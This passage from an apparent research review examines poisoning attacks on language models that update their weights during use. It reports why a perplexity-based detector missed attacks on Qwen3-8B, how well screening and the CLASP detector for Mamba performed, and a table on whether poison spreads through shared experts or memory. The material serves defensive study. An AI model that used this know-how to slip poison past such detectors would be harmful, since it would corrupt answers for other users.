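exceeds a threshold. It caught their own attacks. But Feng, Qu and colleagues applied it to 100 poisoned conversations with Qwen3-8B, 73 of which had succeeded, and it flagged none. Their poison mainly affected one request, so the fall in perplexity was uneven across the fixed set and $d$ stayed low. When they checked every single update instead, the detector flagged 80% of the attacks and 81% of ordinary conversations.

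A separate model that screened each incoming question flagged all 100 attacks before the final request, on average between the sixth and seventh question. Feng, Qu and colleagues don't report how often it flagged ordinary users, and the attacker wasn't trying to get past it. They also tried two attacks that avoid openly harmful questions, but the updates didn't consistently help either one. Screening may therefore leave an attacker with little useful poison, although other kinds of hidden poison haven't been tested.

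Le Mercier and colleagues also developed *CLASP* (2026), which looks for signs of an attack in Mamba's internal activations. They report that it scored 99.3% for detecting hostile documents and 91.6% for previously unseen kinds of phrase, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. They tested it on résumés and haven't yet calibrated it for other uses.

In the table, "measured" verdicts come from tests on the named kind of language model, and "inferred" verdicts follow from how the model works.

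| Image result | Condition in a language model | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison changes other predictions in its batch through BN statistics | Each token normalised separately | Doesn't carry over | Inferred |
| Same, through another shared part | Experts with a capacity limit across users | Carries over | Measured on a modified Mixtral by Hayes and colleagues |
| Same | Experts without a limit, as in DeepSeek-V3 | Only delay crosses between users | Delay measured by Huang and colleagues; unchanged answers inferred |
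| Poisoned weights affect later inputs | Updates kept during a conversation | Carries over, but narrowly | Measured for a TLM adapter by Feng, Qu and colleagues; inferred for Titans and TTT layers |
| Poisoned weights affect other users | Memory shared or kept between users | Probably carries over | Inferred; Hillel and colleagues measured a similar effect in retraining |
| Skipping uncertain inputs reduces damage | Learning favours surprising text | Doesn't carry over | Measured for TLM's threshold; inferred for Titans |
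| A model collapses by confirming its own guesses | Model supplies its own target | Loss of accuracy and stock answers carry over | Measured by Khattar and colleagues |
| Same | Text supplies the target | Need not happen | Inferred |
| Gradient search over pixels finds poison | Input made of separate tokens | Method doesn't carry over, but other searches work | Measured on Mamba by Le Mercier and colleagues |
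| Resets contain the damage | Reset between users | Carries over, except within a conversation | Containment inferred; harm before the reset measured |
| Averaging the weights limits damage | Slowly averaged memory | Plausible, at a cost to recall | Inferred |
| Adaptation under attack can be worse than none | Same inputs given to a frozen model | Carries over | Measured for harmful answers and for mathematics |
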